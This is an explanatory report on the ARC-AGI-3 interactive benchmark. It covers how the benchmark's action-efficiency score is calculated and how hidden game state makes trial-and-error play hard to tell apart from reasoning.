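# Measuring how efficiently AI agents explore: action-efficiency benchmarks and the problem of hidden state

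## What is an interactive reasoning benchmark, and what is hidden state?

An interactive reasoning benchmark tests an AI system by having it play an unfamiliar game. The player, usually a language model or a program built around one, gets no instructions. It has to work out the rules and what counts as winning by making moves and seeing what changes on the screen. The examiner counts the moves. The best-known example is ARC-AGI-3, which the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation released on 25 March 2026. The announcement, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Launch Event* (2026), promised "no instructions, no rules, and no stated goals".

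The designers want the action count to separate a player that understands the game from one that stumbles through it. How well it can do that depends on how much of the game the player can see, because a player can't work out a fact if nothing it has seen bears on it.

### From static puzzles to games

ARC-AGI-3 has two predecessors, both made up of static puzzles. In ARC-AGI-1, from 2019, each task consists of a handful of paired grids, each at most 30 by 30 cells, in up to ten colours. A single rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, for example by mirroring each shape or filling every enclosed area with red. The solver infers the rule and applies it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, uses the same format but requires longer chains of reasoning. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's technical paper on the third benchmark, people take about 30 seconds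 to solve a task from ARC-AGI-1 and about 300 seconds to solve one from ARC-AGI-2.

Such puzzles are static. The puzzle-setter chooses the evidence, and the solver sees all of it at the start and cannot get more. In an interactive test, the player gets evidence only by acting, and different actions reveal different evidence. Lehmann, Aioanei and Vahdati (2026), in *Tycho*, a study of an agent built for ARC-AGI-3, point out that every move both provides evidence about the game and uses up an action that the player cannot get back. So the player has to judge what is worth finding out as well as what is true. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the technical report on the previous year's competition, calls the change to interactive tests the first major change of format since 2019.

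The reason for counting moves comes from *On the Measure of Intelligence*, the paper that accompanied ARC-AGI-1, by the AI researcher François Chollet, who later co-founded ARC Prize. Chollet proposed that intelligence is the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given what it already knew and how much experience it had. Skill alone is a poor guide to intelligence on this view, because a developer can produce it by giving a system enough practice or built-in knowledge. If one player reaches a certain strength at a new board game after fifty games and another reaches it after five million, they are equally skilled, but the first is far more intelligent by Chollet's definition. A static puzzle gives every solver the same number of examples, so the test can't measure how much experience each one needed, whereas an interactive game can measure this by counting moves. ARC Prize's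 *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025), a report on an early trial with a few games, likewise describes intelligence as a "conversion ratio" between information from the environment and the agent's behaviour.

Action efficiency measures how few actions a player needs to complete a level the first time it meets it, compared with a human reference player. The official score, Relative Human Action Efficiency (RHAE), squares the ratio of human actions to the agent's. ARC Prize divides a player's actions into exploration, or probing the environment to learn its rules, and execution, or applying a strategy to reach the goal. People tend to explore briefly and then execute, whereas an agent that tries moves at random may eventually finish a level without any strategy, but using far more actions.

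Exploration and execution are distinct concepts, but they are harder to tell apart in a recording of play. A step towards a door may be exploration, if the player wonders whether the door opens, and also execution, if the door is the way out. The action count doesn't separate the two. The technical paper estimates the share of exploration by comparing the best first attempt at a level with the shortest route known to somebody who already understands the game. The difference is roughly the number of actions used to learn the game.

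### The format of ARC-AGI-3

Each ARC-AGI-3 environment is a self-contained game that does not change while the player is thinking. Each turn, the player receives a frame, which is a 64 by 64 grid of cells, each in one of 16 colours. Sometimes the player receives several frames at once, for instance to show an object sliding across the screen, and can act only after the movement has finished.

The *Actions* page of ARC Prize's official documentation lists seven actions: four that usually correspond to up, down, left and right; a fifth whose effect varies by game, such as rotating something or picking it up; a click on a cell of the player's choice; and an undo. A separate reset command restarts the level. A game may offer only some of the seven actions, and the player is told which ones. If clicking is available, the player is not told which of the 4,096 cells respond to it.

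For scoring, an action is a move that the player submits to the environment. Reasoning, calculations and software tool use between moves do not count as actions.

Each environment has at least six levels. The first is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what earlier ones introduced. The designers drew only on what psychologists call core knowledge: objects persist and collide, shapes have an inside and an outside, things fall, and some objects pursue goals. They excluded letters, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go". Each game is named with a four-character code so that its name doesn't reveal the goal.

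| Set | Environments | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Public | 25 | Open to everyone, as a demonstration of the format |
| Semi-private | 55 | Testing commercial models through an external interface |
| Fully private | 55 | The official ARC Prize competition |

The public games are easier than the private ones by design, and the two sets share few mechanics, so it matters a great deal which set a result comes from. Frontier models scored below 1% on the semi-private set at release. Lehmann and colleagues obtained perfect scores a few months later, but on the 25 public games.

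The public game ls20 gives an idea of what a player faces. In the words of ARC Prize, the task is to "navigate a map while bringing a matching symbol to another object", and the symbol has to go through certain transformations on the way. The player knows none of this. It sees coloured blocks. Rudakov, Shock and Cowley (2025), in *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks*, describe how the levels of the 2025 preview version built on one another. In level 1 the player has to learn to move, and to find an object that changes the shape of a "key" until it fits the exit. Level 2 adds pellets that refill a dwindling supply of steps, and level 3 gives the key a colour that has to match too. By the last level the player can see only part of the map. ("Key" and "exit" are Rudakov and colleagues' words; there is nothing on the screen that looks like either.)

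In ls20, an action can also have an effect far from the player. Banwait (2026) notes in *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* that stepping on a switch changes an icon on a distant part of the display. A player that watches only the squares around it will conclude that the switch does nothing, even though the frame shows the change. The restricted view in the last level is a different obstacle because it limits what the frame shows.

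### State, observation and partial observability

The state of an environment is the full set of facts that determine what will happen next, such as where everything is, how many steps remain, and which switches are on. An observation is what the player sees of the state, which in ARC-AGI-3 is the frame. If every frame is enough to determine the state, the environment is fully observable. Otherwise it is partially observable, and the hidden state is whatever can't be determined from the current frame.

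The standard mathematical description is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It has these elements:

- a set of states *s* and a set of actions *a*;
- a transition rule T(*s*′ | *s*, *a*), which gives the probability that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s*′;
- an observation rule Ω(*o* | *s*), which gives the probability that the player sees *o* when the state is *s*;
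- a reward, which defines what the player is trying to achieve.

"Markov" means that the present state is enough to predict the future, without any record of how it came about. The player has only its history, the sequence of everything it has observed and done so far, and not the state itself. From that history it can infer at most a belief, which here means a probability for each state the environment might be in.

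State aliasing occurs when two different states produce the same observation. In one example from *The GUI Is Not the State* (2026), a study of programs that predict what a phone or computer screen will show next, someone moves a file and then returns to a screen on which the file does not appear. The screen looks the same as it would if the file had not been moved, but opening the destination folder now leads to a different result. The study contains 800 verified pairs of cases from real Android applications in which the screen and the next action are the same but the outcomes differ, because of a moved file, the contents of the clipboard, the order of a list or a running timer. A predictor whose only input is the current screen must make the same prediction for both cases in a pair, so it will be wrong about at least one.

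A game can have hidden state without any randomness. The public ARC-AGI-3 games are deterministic, meaning that the same action in the same state always has the same result, but this does not guarantee that an observer can predict the result from the frame alone. Lehmann and colleagues demonstrate this with a toy level in which the view scrolls along with the player. The frame is identical, cell for cell, at two places in the level, yet a step to the right leads to a different frame from each.

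### Three kinds of hidden state

In a test that counts actions, the important property of a hidden fact is the number of actions needed to discover it, which can range from zero to thousands.

A player can recover some hidden state from its history. Suppose a player flips a switch on move 6 and then walks out of sight of it. On move 20 the frame shows neither the switch nor the door it controls, but a player with a record of its moves knows that the door is open. The same holds for a counter that started from a known value, and for the scrolling view above, provided the player has kept track of its steps. Recovering such facts requires memory but no further actions. It may require a lot of memory, because a player that is still learning the rules cannot tell which details will matter. For this reason, the software that Han, Hu and colleagues (2026) built in *VISTA* to let a model play from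 images stores every past frame in its original form.

Other hidden state has left no trace in the history so far, but an agent can reveal it if it has the skill to choose a test that distinguishes the possibilities. *AGI Maze as a Benchmark Framework for World-Modeling Agents* (Potapov, 2026) describes mazes with rivers that sweep the player downstream, typically by two cells, without any indication of which way the water runs. If a maze is five cells wide and has a river cell in the middle column, a player who steps into the river ends up at the left or right edge without knowing which. Trying to move left will usually settle it, because the outer wall blocks that move only if the river flows left. Some of the mazes also offer a flashlight, which shows what a neighbouring cell contains before the player steps there.

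In the public game tu93, for example, Lehmann and colleagues worked out how a 64-cell bar on the screen relates to a hidden allowance of moves. If the allowance is M, then after *n* moves the number of lit cells is 64(M − *n*)/M, rounded to the nearest whole number. After one move the bar shows 63 lit cells, which is compatible with any allowance from 43 to 127. If it shows 61 after the second move, only 43 to 51 remain possible, so that move has cut the candidates from 85 to nine. A third move rules out none of the nine, but a fourth separates 43–46 from 47–51. The player needs no special experiment here, because any ordinary move shortens the bar.

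A player can discover some facts only by guessing. Suppose that one unmarked cell among the 4,096 in a frame opens the exit, and that clicking any other cell has no effect. Each failed click eliminates only one cell, so a player that never repeats a click needs about 2,048 clicks on average, however intelligent it is. Now suppose that a wrong click produces one colour if the right cell comes later in reading order and another if it comes earlier. The player can then rule out about half of the remaining cells with each click, so it never needs more than thirteen. The hidden fact is the same in both games, but a wrong click reveals more in the second. Whether a player can find a fact by testing or only by guessing therefore depends on the responses the designer builds into the game as much as on the fact itself.

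A fact can also change category during play. Once the player has clicked the right cell, its position is part of the history, and after a reset the player needs only one click to hit it. If the next level moves the cell and again gives no clue, the player has to start guessing from scratch.

### Unstated rules and unseen reasoning

Hidden state is different from missing instructions, though people often confuse the two. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) notes that ARC-AGI-3 players aren't told what the objects represent, how the controls affect them, or what completes a level. Those are unstated rules. A game has hidden state if a player who knew all the rules still couldn't predict the result of every move from the current frame. Poker has hidden state because players can't see each other's hands, whereas someone who watches draughts without knowing the rules can still see the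 whole board.

Unknown rules and hidden state behave differently in a game with levels, even though a rule can always be treated as a part of the state that never changes, as some theories of learning do. In the formal model of Lehmann and colleagues, all the levels of a game share the same mechanics, while each level has its own starting state. A player that works out a rule in level 1 can use it for the rest of the game, so learning the rule may save several times as many actions as it took, whereas knowing which switches were on in level 1 doesn't help in level 2.

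The amount of hidden state in ARC-AGI-3 is disputed. Potapov includes it in a group of benchmarks, describes many of them as "effectively fully observable", and argues that they test the discovery of rules more than the tracking of a world the player cannot see. That may be fair for many levels, but it seems too strong for the whole benchmark. While the games were in development, ARC Prize used its *ARC-AGI-3* web page to ask the public for ideas, and listed hidden state first among the mechanics it welcomed. The designers' software for mapping levels identifies each position by both the frame and the hidden state, which would be unnecessary if the frame were always sufficient. Specific games also have hidden state, such as the restricted view in ls20 and the move allowance in tu93. The technical paper does not give the number of environments with hidden state, so its extent in the private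 sets is unknown.

Hidden state is also sometimes confused with the model's own reasoning. A language model may write thousands of words of reasoning before it submits a move, and its developer may choose not to show them to the examiner or anyone else. That reasoning is not part of the environment, and it affects the game only through the model's actions. The model's memory is also separate from the environment. If the software around the model has discarded the frame from move 6, the model no longer has the position of the switch. That position can still be recovered from the history, and a player with better notes could recover it without taking another action.

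## How is the number of actions turned into a score?

For each level that an agent completes, ARC Prize divides the action count of a person who was also new to the game by the agent's count, and squares the result. It then averages over the levels of each game, giving later levels more weight, and finally over all the games. The final score, called RHAE, is a percentage between 0 and 100. ARC Prize describes the procedure in its documentation, on the page *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*, and in the technical paper, but the two versions differ in one detail.

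For example, in an invented game with five levels, the human counts are 10, 20, 25, 30 and 40 actions. The agent needs 8, 20, 50 and 60 actions for the first four levels and never finishes the fifth.

### What counts as an action

Only moves submitted to the game count, so an agent can run calculations for an hour between moves without lowering its score. ARC Prize also doesn't count "retries", by which it means retries within the model, such as a second attempt at composing a reply.

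When an agent retries a level, the moves from its failed attempts still count. The reset command also counts as an action, notes Rodionov (2026) in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, a comparison of four agents built on the same coding assistant. The agent has to reset after a loss because the game accepts no other command. Suppose the human count for a level is 20, and the agent loses on its 30th move, resets, and then finishes in nine moves. Its count is 40 and it gets a quarter of the credit, even though its second attempt took less than half as many moves as the human. That seems right for a test of learning, because otherwise an agent could learn from dozens of failed attempts and have only the last one scored.

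The ordinary programming interface lets an agent restart the whole game by resetting twice in a row, which would open the same loophole. ARC Prize's competition requires a mode in which a game reset only resets the level, and an agent can open each environment only once.

### The score for one level

Let *h* be the human baseline for a level and *a* the number of actions the agent took. Since a revision in 2026, the baseline has been roughly the median number of actions among the testers who completed the level. The agent's efficiency is *h*/*a*, and its level score, before any cap, is (*h*/*a*)². An unfinished level scores zero.

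| Agent's actions, as a multiple of the human count | Credit if the score were linear | Credit with the square |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 1.5 | 67% | 44% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 3 | 33% | 11% |
| 5 | 20% | 4% |
| 10 | 10% | 1% |

*ARC-AGI-3* justifies the square on the grounds that a linear score is too generous to wasteful play. An agent that needs twice as many actions as a person would still get half the credit, and the score would distinguish poorly between near-human play and clearly worse play. This argument supports a penalty steeper than linear, but not the exponent two specifically, since a cube would serve the same purpose more harshly.

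Squaring also changes how much each extra action lowers the score. On a level with a human count of 20, an agent that takes 21 actions instead of 20 loses 9.3 percentage points, about twice the 4.8 points it would lose under a linear score. An agent that takes 61 actions instead of 60 loses only 0.4 points. So the first few wasted actions lower the score the most, and an agent that is already far behind loses almost nothing by trying more moves.

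According to the changelog of its software toolkit, ARC Prize introduced both the squaring and the level weights on 9 March 2026, about two weeks before the benchmark's release. A level score of 0.5 under the older toolkit became 0.25, so results from before that date are not comparable with later ones.

An agent can also beat the human count, so the score for each level is capped. The technical paper gives the example of a level that takes a person 20 actions and that an agent finishes in two by exploiting a flaw. The ratio is 10 and its square is 100, so this one level would outweigh the rest of the game. ARC Prize first capped the level score at 100% and later raised the cap to 115%. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that under the 100% cap, a player could beat the baseline by a wide margin on every level but one and still end up below 100%, because nothing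 could make up for the single weak level.

The two official versions disagree about where this cap applies:

- Documentation: level score = min(1.15, (*h*/*a*)²), so the maximum is 1.15.
- Technical paper: level score = (min(1.15, *h*/*a*))², so the maximum is 1.15² = 1.3225.

The paper's formula is probably a mistake, since the paper's text gives the range of a level score as 0% to 115%. The difference still matters for agents that use fewer actions than the human. Under the documentation's rule, an agent gets the maximum bonus of 15% once it uses about 7% fewer actions. Under the paper's formula, it has to use 13% fewer to get the maximum, but the bonus is 32%.

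### From levels to games, and from games to the total

Each level's weight is its number. In a game with five levels, the weights add up to 15, so the first level contributes 1/15 of the game score and the last contributes 5/15. The designers want the tutorial level to count least because an agent may get through it by luck. (The paper's formula assumes five levels throughout, although real environments have at least six. With six levels, the first is worth 4.8% of the game and the last 28.6%.)

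| Level | Weight | Human | Agent | Ratio *h*/*a* | Score (documentation) | Score (paper's formula) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 8 | 1.25 | 1.15 | 1.3225 |
| 2 | 2 | 20 | 20 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 25 | 50 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 4 | 30 | 60 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 5 | 40 | unfinished | – | 0 | 0 |

The documentation's rule gives a weighted sum of 1.15 + 2 + 0.75 + 1 = 4.9 and a game score of 4.9/15 = 32.7%. The paper's formula gives a sum of 5.0725 and a game score of 33.8%.

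A second cap limits the game score to the weighted share of levels that the agent completed. If it completed *k* of *n* levels, the cap is *k*(*k* + 1) / (*n*(*n* + 1)), which for four levels out of five is 20/30, or 66.7%. The agent in the example scores well below that, so the cap has no effect. It matters for an agent that is fast but gets stuck. Without the cap, an agent that finished four levels at the maximum of 1.15 each would score 76.7% without completing the last level.

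An agent that completes every level can score at most 100% for the game, but scores above 100% on some levels can offset scores below 100% on others. The amount they can offset depends on which level cap applies. Suppose the agent reaches the maximum score on levels 1 to 4, and the human count for the last level is 40 actions. The agent can then take up to 47 actions on the last level under the documentation's rule, or 67 under the paper's formula, and still score 100% for the game.

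Action counts are compared level by level because, if they were added up over the whole game, the longest levels would determine nearly all of the score. The technical paper gives the example of the public game vc33, in which level 1 takes fewer than five actions and level 6 takes about 50. Using 10% more actions on level 6 would add about five to the total, which is more than level 1 takes altogether. With a single total, an agent could also waste moves on one level as long as it stayed within budget for the game.

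The total score is the unweighted mean over all environments, so a long game counts no more than a short one. In competition mode, an environment that the agent never opens counts as zero.

The score combines completion and efficiency, so readers can't tell from it alone which of them an agent lacked. In one of Rodionov's comparisons on the 25 public games, using GPT-5.4 as the underlying model, an agent that kept its notes on the game as text scored 40.7% and left 71 levels unsolved. An agent that also had to write its understanding of the game as a program scored 44.7%, even though it left 73 levels unsolved. Its higher score must have come from solving levels with more weight or from using fewer actions on the levels it solved.

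### Stopping slow agents

The benchmark has no hard limit on actions per level. However, when ARC Prize tests commercial models, it stops an agent that has used five times the human count on a level, because a full evaluation can cost tens of thousands of dollars. ARC Prize considers the effect on scores negligible. An agent that needed more actions than this to finish would have had an efficiency below 1/5. Efficiency is squared to give the score, so the agent loses at most 4% of that level's credit.

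The calculation is right for the level where the agent is stuck, but it leaves out the later levels, which the agent cannot reach without finishing that one. Suppose an agent in the five-level game matches the human on every level except the second, where it needs 101 actions and the human needs 20. Without a cutoff, it would score 87.2%. If it is stopped after 100 actions on level 2, it scores only the 6.7% it earned on level 1. Few agents are likely to fail that badly on one level and match the human on the rest, but a level that hides something the player can find only by guessing could produce this pattern.

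Rodionov instead used a flat limit of 1,500 actions per level, and acknowledges that this may be tight for some games. The largest human baseline in the public set is 578 actions, for level 6 of the game dc22. An agent that reached the limit there could have lost up to 15% of the level's credit, since (578/1,500)² is 0.148.

### The model for the score: Success weighted by Path Length

RHAE has a predecessor in robotics, which the technical paper names as its inspiration. In *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents* (2018), Anderson, Chang and colleagues proposed Success weighted by Path Length (SPL) for robots and simulated agents that have to find their way to a goal. Over *N* trials,

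SPL = (1/*N*) Σ *S*ᵢ · *ℓ*ᵢ / max(*p*ᵢ, *ℓ*ᵢ)

where *S*ᵢ is 1 if the agent reached the goal in trial *i* and 0 if it did not, *ℓ*ᵢ is the length of the shortest path from start to goal, and *p*ᵢ is the length of the path that the agent took. As in RHAE, failure earns nothing and a detour reduces the credit. But SPL is linear: an agent that walks twice the shortest distance gets half the credit, not a quarter.

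More importantly, the scores differ in what they compare the agent with. A score based on the shortest path compares it with someone who already has a map. For example, a robot in an unfamiliar building might have a goal 10 metres away behind one of two identical doors, where opening the wrong one adds another 10 metres. It will guess right half the time and score 1, and otherwise score 0.5, for an average of 0.75. No strategy can do better without knowing which door is right, so an average below 1 doesn't show that the robot explored poorly.

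RHAE avoids this by comparing the agent with a person who was also new to the level. Suppose the shortest solution, for a player who knows the rules, takes 10 actions, and the human baseline on a first attempt is 25. An agent that also takes 25 would score 40% against the shortest solution, but it scores 100% under RHAE because the baseline includes the 15 extra actions the person used to find out how the level works.

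A human count depends on who took the test and how lucky they were, whereas anyone with a floor plan can compute a shortest path. An agent can also beat a human count, so RHAE needs a cap, which has already been revised. SPL needs no cap because no agent can beat a shortest path. Finally, a human baseline allows for exploration only on average. If the tester who set the baseline opened the right door by luck, an agent that opens the wrong one travels twice the distance and scores 25%, even though it had no way to know which door was right.

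### Does the square exaggerate the gap between humans and AI?

When the benchmark appeared, ARC Prize reported that humans could solve 100% of the environments and that frontier models scored below 1%. In *momom2's shortform*, the pseudonymous forum writer momom2 called the comparison "basically p-hacking", meaning that the designers had chosen their metric to get the result. One of momom2's objections is that the formula punishes play below the human level quadratically "for no reason", and that the score is therefore informative mainly for agents already close to human performance.

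The designers square efficiency to mark down blind search, so it fits their aim that five times and ten times the human count both earn next to nothing. The cutoff limits how much of the gap at launch could have been due to the square. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50% on the semi-private set. If the same human counts determined both the cutoff and the score, every level the model completed had an efficiency of at least 1/5 and earned at least 4% of its credit. An agent that finished every level just before the cutoff would have scored 4%, eight times as much as Opus 4.6, so the model must have left most of the benchmark unfinished. At these efficiencies, removing the square multiplies a level's credit by five at most, so a linear formula could not have raised the model's score above 2.5%.

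Squaring therefore explains very little of the original gap, but it matters much more in the middle of the range. An agent that finishes every level with twice the human action count scores 25% instead of 50%, which is the largest loss that squaring can cause.

A related complaint is better supported. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* pointed out at launch that the figures for humans and machines are not on the same scale. The human 100% means that at least two testers completed each environment. The average human RHAE would be lower, since many testers did not finish and about half of those who finished a level were slower than the present baseline. Working from the published charts with the help of a language model, momom2 roughly estimates the human average at between 40% and 80%. Even the lower end is 80 times the score of Opus 4.6.

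The strongest models have since begun to use fewer actions than the baseline, so the square no longer penalises them. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median tester on 96% of levels, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. For such models, the caps limit what the score can measure. One of Rodionov's agents, running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, completed every public level with fewer than half as many actions in total as the human baseline and scored about 99%, while a person who exactly matched the baseline on every level would have scored 100%.

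### How much should an agent explore?

An agent that explores too little acts on a wrong idea of the game, but every extra action lowers its score. *Explore Before You Solve* (Liew, May 2026) tries to turn this trade-off into a theory of the squared score. Liew defines speed as the expected value of 1/*a*, where *a* is the agent's action count, and depth as the average information the agent gains per exploratory action. Liew argues that RHAE is highest for agents that cannot increase either without reducing the other. The argument assumes that the trade-off between speed and depth is convex, which Liew proves only for a class of simple environments.

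The simplest of these has two possible rules, each equally likely, and one exploratory action reveals which one holds. Acting on the right rule takes *k* actions, while acting on the wrong one wastes *M* actions before time runs out. With Liew's values of *k* = 5 and *M* = 100, an agent that explores first always takes 6 actions. An agent that guesses takes 5 half the time and 100 the other half, or 52.5 on average. Exploring first takes fewer actions on average whenever *M* is greater than *k* + 2.

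Slight under-exploration lowers the score in direct proportion to the shortfall, as Liew derives in the paper's appendix. Near the human level, the square of 1 − *x* is about 1 − 2*x*, so a small shortfall *x* lowers the score by about 2*x*, the same doubling that applies to an extra action. This contradicts the paper's main proposition, that a small departure from the ideal trade-off has only a second-order effect, which would make the loss from slight under-exploration negligible.

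A second difficulty is that Liew squares a ratio of average action counts, whereas ARC Prize scores each run separately. Suppose the human baseline in the toy example is 6. The guessing agent then gets (6/52.5)², or 1.3%, by Liew's method. Scored run by run, it reaches the cap of 115% half the time and gets almost nothing otherwise, which averages about 58%. The agent that explores gets 100% every time, so it still scores higher, but by far less than the theory implies. An agent that was more than 87% sure of the rule would even score higher on average by skipping the test. The two methods differ so much because one very long run dominates an average of action counts, but can lose only its own credit when runs are scored separately.

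Liew also tested the idea, with an agent that explores, checks its hypothesis and then plans. It ran on a very small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, and played five of the public games with different allowances for exploration:

| Exploratory actions allowed | Games won, of 5 | Reported score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.529 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.2645 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.529 |

These figures cannot show how much exploration is best. As Liew acknowledges, the score in the first row is zero because the software's planning step does not act unless exploration has supplied a hypothesis. The other scores are the number of wins multiplied by 1.3225 and divided by five, so every win counted at the maximum and efficiency made no difference. Liew's formula also omits the level weights and the limit on a game's score. Under the official rules, an agent that wins two games out of five and completes no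 levels in the other three cannot score above 40%.

The wins are doubtful. The agent won the game ft09 with its first action, but ft09 has six levels and nobody can legitimately complete them all in one move. Liew found that in 18 of the 25 public games, including ft09, a click without coordinates crashes part of the toolkit, which then reports a win. In each of four runs that Liew examined, an error message appeared immediately before the win. Liew maintains that the agent's results do not depend on the crash, but a software fault seems the more likely explanation.

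In a larger trial on all 25 public games, an agent that alternated between reasoning and acting, with no separate exploration phase, won eight games, against three or four for Liew's design. Liew points out that the alternating agent could spend all of its 50 actions on a mixture of exploring and executing, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the separate phase. The paper advises exploring for about 40% of the human count on the first level. This figure comes from the trial with four allowances and five games, and Liew presents it as a working value, not a law.

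## Why does hidden state make trial and error look like intelligence?

If nothing a player can observe gives a clue to the answer, even a brilliant player has no way to save actions. That player and a program that tries every option in turn will need the same number of actions on average, so counting actions can't distinguish them.

### A door with 64 buttons

Suppose a level has a door and 64 buttons, one of which opens the door and completes the level. It is played by a person who reasons and by an enumerator, a program that presses the buttons one after another and never repeats a press. The right button is in a random position, so the enumerator needs between 1 and 64 presses, or 32.5 on average. The scores below follow the version of RHAE in ARC Prize's documentation.

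In the "marked" version, the right button is the same colour as the door. The person presses it first, so the human count is 1. The enumerator doesn't use colour, so its expected score is (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/64²)/64, or about 2.5%.

In the "lamp" version, all the buttons look alike, but a player can select any group of them with one action, and a lamp lights up if the right button is in the group. The person tests 32 buttons, then 16 of those that remain, and so on. After six tests only one candidate is left, and the person presses it with the seventh action. The enumerator doesn't use the lamp, and its expected score is about 21%.

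In the "blind" version, the buttons look alike, there is no lamp, and a wrong press does nothing, so the person can only guess. The median human count is 33, and the enumerator's expected score rises to about 83%.

| Version | Human count | Enumerator's average count | Enumerator's expected score | Reasoner's expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked | 1 | 32.5 | 2.5% | 100% |
| Lamp | 7 | 32.5 | 21% | 100% |
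| Blind | 33 | 32.5 | 83% | 83% |

The enumerator plays in exactly the same way in all three versions. Its score rises only because the people it is compared with need more actions. (Even the reasoner gets less than 100% in the blind version, because long searches lose more credit than short ones can gain. Finding the button within 30 presses earns the maximum of 115%, but finding it on the last press earns 27%.)

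In the blind version, even a clever player cannot do better by choosing the order of presses, because evidence in a deterministic game can only rule possibilities out. *Memento 3* (2026), which describes another agent for ARC-AGI-3, makes the general point that the record of play eliminates the models it contradicts and leaves the relative odds of the others unchanged. Each button starts with a 1 in 64 chance of being right, and after one wrong press, each of the other 63 has a 1 in 63 chance. The untried buttons are always equally likely to be right, so every order of pressing them gives the same distribution of action counts.

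Changing the formula therefore can't help, because a cube instead of a square, or any other penalty based on the action count, would lower both players' scores by the same amount. The problem is the game, which gives the player almost nothing to reason about. A lamp test yields one bit of information, enough to halve the candidates, whereas a blind press yields about 0.12 bits on average.

The argument assumes that the player has no other reason to prefer one button over another. A player who suspects that designers rarely put the answer in a corner might do slightly better than chance, but only by using knowledge about designers, and the level is supposed to test whether the player can learn the game.

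ARC Prize's cutoff at five times the human count doesn't solve the problem either. It would allow the enumerator five presses in the marked version, 35 in the lamp version, and 165 in the blind version. The enumerator never needs more than 64 presses, so it would finish the level 8%, 55%, and 100% of the time, respectively. In a game with six such levels, it would finish all six about once in 4.4 million attempts in the marked version, 2.7% of the time in the lamp version, and every time in the blind version.

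### Looking for a clue that isn't there

So far the reasoner has known that the blind version contains no clue, but a real player has to find that out. Studying the frame takes no actions, but experiments do. Suppose the human testers and the reasoner each use six actions on experiments that reveal nothing, such as walking around the room, before they start pressing buttons. The human median is then 39 actions, and the reasoner's expected score is about 85%. The enumerator's is higher, about 93%, because it skips these experiments, even though checking for a clue is sensible.

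Something like this happened in one of the public ARC-AGI-3 games. *Twin* (Skoutnev, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that writes a program to simulate the game it is playing. The agent may not make a move until its program reproduces every move seen so far. The paper compares it with a stripped-down agent that used the same model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, in the same coding assistant, but without the simulation program or the checks. Over the 25 public games, the full agent averaged 93.3% and the stripped-down agent 61.1%. The full agent did at least as well on every game except sc25.

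Level 4 of sc25 has a hidden countdown. According to Skoutnev and colleagues, this means the full agent must use real actions to test every hypothesis about the right order of moves. The agent used 647 of its 701 actions on that level and never finished it. The stripped-down agent used trial and error, completed five of the six levels, and scored 44.8%. The full agent's reported score was 32.7%, which is too high, because the official maximum for completing three of six levels is 28.6%.

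However, players don't have to guess blindly in sc25. Ten of the 15 people who tried it in ARC Prize's human study completed it. OPINE-World, another agent that builds a model of the game, also finished all six levels, and it took 32 actions on level 4, compared with a human baseline of 83. OPINE-World used a different language model, Claude Opus 4.8, and a single run may have been lucky. Still, the result suggests that a good model of the game helps on this level and that the full agent in *Twin* had a poor one. The example therefore shows that modelling can take more actions than trial and error, but not that trial and error was the best possible approach.

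The game bp35 also hides a lot, but there the same two agents did the opposite. The screen shows about 11 rows of a 28-row map, and the exit starts 16 rows above the top of the first frame. Neither agent could deduce what was up there. Skoutnev and colleagues tested the full agent's program on unseen areas, and it nearly always predicted empty sky and got only 0.1% of the platforms and other objects right. But a single move could reveal a new strip of the map, and the full agent saved each strip in its program so that it never had to look again. It completed all nine levels in 529 actions, compared with 651 for the human baseline, and scored 100%. The stripped-down agent used 1,303 actions, completed five levels and scored 2.5%.

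Skoutnev and colleagues say that bp35 "hides map, not state", since nothing changes out of sight. In this report's terms, the unseen map is also hidden state, but it behaves like the lamp version of the button game. A player has to use actions to find things out, and each of those actions reveals a lot of information that remains valid.

### How hidden state defeats blind search

The button game needs only one correct press, but most levels need a sequence of moves. With four possible actions, there are about 1.1 trillion sequences of 20 moves. Search programs reduce the work by recognising positions they have already visited. They build a map of positions and try each action once in each position. If two routes lead to the same position, the program explores onwards from it only once.

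A program that receives only frames has to decide whether two positions are the same, and the obvious way is to compare their frames. Hidden state makes this unreliable because different states can produce the same frame, a problem called state aliasing. *The GUI Is Not the State* traces the idea to work by Chrisman in 1992.

A hypothetical game has a lever and a door. Pulling the lever permanently unlocks the door, but nothing on the screen changes. Pushing the door wins the game if it is unlocked and otherwise does nothing. A search program that pulls the lever first will then push the door and win. If it pushes the door first, nothing happens. It then pulls the lever, but because the frame hasn't changed, it treats the position as one where it has already tried everything and stops, one move away from winning. A program that chooses moves at random and keeps no map will win after four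 moves on average.

The search program could instead treat every history of moves as a separate position. That would avoid the mistake but bring back the trillion sequences. It could also work out which hidden facts matter and track only those, but this requires some understanding of the game. Lehmann and colleagues prove a lower bound on how much a player must track. If two histories could lead to different results under some sequence of future moves, any representation that can predict the game must distinguish them. The current frame is therefore insufficient whenever two such histories end in the same frame with the same actions available, for example when they differ in a switch, timer or carried item that the frame doesn't show.

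A full record is not enough by itself. *The GUI Is Not the State* tested predictors on phone apps and found that giving them the complete history of screens and actions corrected only a limited share of their mistakes, while giving them the true hidden state corrected most. The history contained the answer, but the predictors often failed to extract it.

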